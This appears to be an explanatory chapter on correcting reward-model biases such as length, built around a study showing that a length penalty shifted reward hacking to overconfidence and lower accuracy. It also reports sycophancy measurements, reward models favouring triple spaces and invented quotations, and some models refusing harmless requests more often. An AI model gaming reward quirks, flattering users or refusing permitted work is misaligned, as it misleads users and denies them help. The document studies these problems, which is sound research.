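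If a score rewards relevance directly, no one has to decide how many emotional words are too many. Suppose a university multiplies AURA's score by a relevance rating from 0 to 1, and gives the tutoring answer 1 and the angry answer 0.3. Their scores become 0.33 and 0.22, so the useful answer now ranks first. But the padded version of the tutoring answer is just as relevant as the original, so it still scores higher, 0.72 to 0.33. A score that counts only distinct relevant facts would rate those two versions equally.

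Relevance was also the best predictor of useful interview responses in the study by Ivey and colleagues, though an automatic relevance rating would itself become a target. None of the correction experiments described here tested first-person pronouns or emotional words, and none trained a survey chatbot on a corrected score.

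## Experiments on corrections that shift the problem to another feature

Removing the reward for length can make training favour another feature that raises the score without improving the replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this problem and demonstrates it in a training run. Most of the correction experiments described so far would not have detected it, because they measured length and overall win rate but few other features.

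### Shorter replies, higher confidence and more errors

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO. Its reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, minus a penalty for each token:

reward used in training = reward-model score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

The experiment used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8), with four models trained from different random seeds at each value. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 8 points.

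After 600 training steps, they gave the 12 trained models and the starting model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. For each open question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. The averages were:

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
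| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened replies as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the models trained with the strongest penalty answered far fewer open questions correctly, while their stated confidence rose slightly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, with 15 of the 19 added points due to lower accuracy and four to higher confidence.

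In the runs with no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at about their starting levels, although the reward model, prompts and number of steps were the same. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not make the model overconfident, and the change was caused by the penalty.

How it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model stopped hedging because reward models give confident answers higher scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also adds roughly ten tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.8 points at λ = 8, so dropping it should improve both parts of the reward. But a bolder tone doesn't explain why a model would fail questions it used to answer correctly. The researchers did not test whether confidence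 had more influence on the reward after training, or whether the penalised models refused to answer more often.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for open-question accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for a single model would be about three points either way, so most of the interval's width comes from differences between the four models. The changes at λ = 4 are too small to be conclusive.

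The penalty had no clear effect on how often models abandoned correct answers when challenged, a sign of sycophancy. They did so 58% of the time with no penalty and 60% with the strongest penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment trained one small model with one reward model on one set of prompts, and no independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest earlier evidence is in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao et al., 2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise. Miao and colleagues tried a fixed length penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The penalised models' win rates still fell late in training, apparently because the models had become too ready to refuse requests. The paper gives examples of these refusals but does not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

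### Why a second feature moves

A simple model from the same paper shows how removing one reward can change another feature. Suppose a reward model adds up three features, each measured in standard deviations:

reward = length + confidence + quality

Only quality matters to the reader, so the developer removes length from the sum. In the starting model's replies, length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and −0.5 with confidence, because long replies tend to hedge. Confidence and quality are unrelated.

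If the features follow a normal distribution and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, training moves each feature by its own weight in the reward plus the other features' weights times their correlations with it. For confidence, the calculation is

with length in the reward: 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

without length in the reward: 1

The same calculation for all three features gives:

| Feature | Change with original reward | Change with corrected reward |
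|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.3 | +1.0 |

By favouring longer replies, the original reward also encouraged hedging, which offset half of the reward for confidence. The correction removed that offset, although the developer had not changed the reward for confidence. The correction also lowered quality, because the longer replies had been somewhat better.

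Language models may well have correlations like these. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models can write longer replies when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and elaborate. Lamparth and colleagues also re-analysed a dataset from Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), which includes language models' replies to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Among 14,375 of these replies from eight models, those that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour replies that side with the user.

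That risk is only a possibility, since the analysis is observational. The same models also gave simple verdicts on each post in answer to a separate question, and these verdicts had no reliable link with length. In the training run, sycophancy did not rise significantly when replies became shorter.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

To classify a correction, one compares a model trained on the original reward with a model trained on the corrected one. The result depends on whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed. A feature is spurious if it reveals nothing more about quality once the question and the other features are known. The possible outcomes are:

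| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues classify the run with the strongest penalty as harmful substitution. They measure quality by accuracy on open questions and treat confidence as the spurious feature.

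These definitions count any change in a second feature, even a desirable one. If a length correction also made a model less flattering and improved its answers, the result would still count as a "contaminated" success. Anyone using the categories therefore needs to report whether each feature increased or decreased.

Overcorrection can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version should beat the original reward. Or it may remove something useful, such as the detail in longer answers, in which case it won't help at any strength. Developers can tell which cause applies by repeating the training with, for example, a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.

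The outcome can also depend on which texts the developer uses to estimate the bias. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that curves with length, so that its slope differs between short and long texts. When they used texts of average length for the estimate, the correction penalised length and lowered true quality by 0.10 standard deviations. When they used texts that were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the same procedure rewarded length and raised true quality by 0.14 standard deviations.

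### Why audit scores cannot separate these outcomes

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit distribution, such as the paired replies in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit texts alone can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit text.

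The proof uses the three-feature reward above. In the audit texts, length, confidence and quality are unrelated, and the correction again removes length from the sum. A developer then trains four different starting models on the original and corrected rewards. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the results are:

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
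|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof gives B and C a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls instead of rising. The argument works either way.)

All four rows use the same audit texts, reward and correction, so their audit scores are the same. Only the starting model differs, and the audit does not measure it, so a developer who relies on the audit alone could approve a correction that helps one model and harms another.

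The theorem shows that audits can fail, but not how often. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 with best-of-n selection and 0.61 with PPO. An audit can therefore help a developer rule out poor reward models, but those with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

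As an exception, a developer can predict the outcome of training if the audit texts come from the starting model. The developer uses the formula for the optimal policy to give more weight to texts that training would make more common. This prediction becomes unreliable when training favours replies that the starting model rarely writes.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the order of the replies unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. A correction often changes the spread of the scores, so a model may write shorter replies partly because the reward has become weaker overall. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

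### What to measure instead

Their second theorem states that the outcome can always be identified from the outputs of both trained models, given a measure of true quality and a list of spurious features. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows what evidence a developer needs. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate what models write, but their ratings alone cannot distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one.

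The choice of quality measure matters a great deal. If the researchers had tested only multiple-choice accuracy, the strongest penalty would have looked harmless.

Averages can also hide a change. If half of a model's answers moved from 80% confidence to 100% and the other half moved to 60%, the average would stay at 80%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their definitions, which compare only averages.

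A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can also rule out substitution only among those three features, and a reward model may favour much odder ones. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, by Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026), independently audited Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the training run. Lamparth and colleagues report that the audit found the model favoured triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials, although an AI judge disfavoured both. A trained policy would not necessarily learn to exploit these preferences, but few developers would think to track triple spaces.

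These measurements are still needed when a method corrects several biases at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* argues that earlier methods mostly target a single bias or assume simple linear relationships, and proposes a method for more complex and varied biases. A broader correction leaves fewer known features to exploit, but the biases found in the audit can still differ from those in the trained model's writing.

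### Two published corrections under best-of-n selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for length. The one from Huang and colleagues calibrates rewards with local regression, and the one from Fein and colleagues removes a direction inside the reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the reply it scored highest, with and without the corrections.

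By the usual check, calibration worked very well. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all replies to all prompts. But among replies to the same prompt, the only ones that best-of-n selection compares, the correlation changed quite differently. The win rates below compare the replies chosen after each correction with the original choices, adjusted for length:

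| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
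| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, four of the five reward models favoured shorter replies to the same prompt. One of the four had already done so before calibration, and the other three had switched.

An example with two prompts shows how this can happen. Replies of 100 and 200 words to the first prompt score 1.0 and 1.2. Replies of 300 and 400 words to the second score 3.0 and 3.2. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.002 per word. But a line through all four replies has a slope of 0.0084, because the second prompt has both longer replies and higher scores. Subtracting that slope gives:

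| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score minus 0.0084 × words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| First | 200 | 1.2 | −0.48 |
| Second | 300 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Second | 400 | 3.2 | −0.16 |

After the correction, the overall correlation between length and score is zero, but the shorter reply now scores higher on both prompts, where the longer one used to. This happened because the per-word penalty treated a difference between the prompts as an effect of length.

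On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect. All five reward models ended up favouring longer answers to the same problem, and the average strength of the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.076 to 0.096. The accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Calibration had mostly small effects on quality, moving every win rate by less than two points from 50%. Two fell significantly, two rose significantly, and one result was inconclusive. The re-test used calibration at full strength, and a partial correction might have avoided some of the reversals.

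Removing a direction did better on four of the five reward models. It did worst on AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though it brought that model's correlation close to zero, so a weak correlation within prompts doesn't guarantee better replies. Several of the researchers who ran the re-test also helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

None of these results shows that the problem shifted to another feature. The researchers did not measure confidence, sycophancy or other features in the chosen replies, so overcorrection could equally explain the losses. The re-test shows that a correction can pass its own check and still fail when someone uses the reward model to choose replies.

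### What 30 published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success:

- Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-test above.
- Twelve reported better outputs but not enough about other features to rule out substitution. They include ODIN and the methods of Kim and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues.
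- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of what a trained policy wrote.

Even without the missing measurements, a large rise in win rate is good evidence of improvement, and many of the twelve may have succeeded without shifting the problem to another feature. But none of the 30 works measured the confidence expressed in a trained policy's replies, the feature that rose in the experiment with the length penalty.

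*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2026) reports a possible side effect of correcting a reward model. The corrected model chose refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the original did, at every number of candidate replies tested.

Some of the classifications are open to dispute. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a length penalty on a summarisation task. At one setting, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% or lower. Park and colleagues described the fall as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each result comes from a single training run, so neither calculation measures how much the win rate would vary between runs.

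### Applying the advice to a survey chatbot

Lamparth and colleagues wrote their recommendations for developers of reward models, but the same risk arises in a survey chatbot scored on length, self-disclosure and emotion. The following application to AURA is hypothetical because nobody has tested a corrected version.

Suppose the university decides that AURA overvalues long answers and removes the length component. The other weights add up to 0.80, so a developer might divide the score by 0.80 to restore its range. This increases the weight on emotion from 0.35 to about 0.44, and adding one "horrible" to a neutral answer now raises its score by 0.24 instead of 0.19. The angry answer from the opening example drops from 0.73 to 0.67 and the tutoring answer from 0.33 to 0.31, so the gap between them narrows only from 0.40 to 0.36.

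Leaving the score undivided would also lower the angry answer's score to 0.53, moving it from high engagement to medium, which could change the question AURA asks next. Changes in the score would be smaller, and so would the rewards.

In the TigerGPT conversations, answer length rose with both the pronoun score and the emotion score, so questions that draw out pronouns and feelings may still draw out long answers.

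To find out what the correction does, the university could follow these steps:

1. Before the trial, choose a measure of quality that the score does not use, such as the number of relevant facts in each answer. List the features that might change, including length, pronouns, emotional words, vague answers, the mix of questions and the number of people who leave early.
2. Randomly assign students to three chatbots. The first asks question types at fixed frequencies, the second uses the original score and the third uses the corrected one.
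3. Compare the answers the three chatbots actually collect. Rescoring old TigerGPT answers would only repeat the audit.
4. Report the average and the spread of every listed feature, and of the score itself.
5. If the number of relevant facts falls, try weaker versions of the correction.
6. Repeat the trial with another group, such as staff, and with another language model writing the questions.

The second chatbot is a control, like the runs with no penalty. Without it, the university could not tell whether a change came from the correction or simply from adapting the questions to a score. The last step matters because whether a correction helps or harms can depend on the starting point, as the first theorem shows.

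With 800 students per chatbot and one answer sampled from each, the averages might be:

| Average per answer | Fixed frequencies | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| First-person pronouns | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Emotion score | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Relevant facts, coded blind | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Compared with the original score, the correction made answers slightly shorter but more emotional, with fewer relevant facts. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 facts per answer, the 95% interval for that loss is about 0.05 to 0.35 facts. The university could reasonably call this harmful substitution and return to the original score or, better, to the fixed frequencies, which yielded more facts in fewer words.

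That verdict assumes the extra emotion is spurious. If students' feelings are part of what the university needs to know, the coders should count them as relevant facts. The university has to decide this before the trial, or it could choose whichever definition makes its correction look successful.

A reward for relevance needs the same checks. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), in which Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained a model with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, the model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on accuracy and completeness. A survey chatbot that rewards relevance could similarly collect answers that stay on topic but leave out part of what happened.
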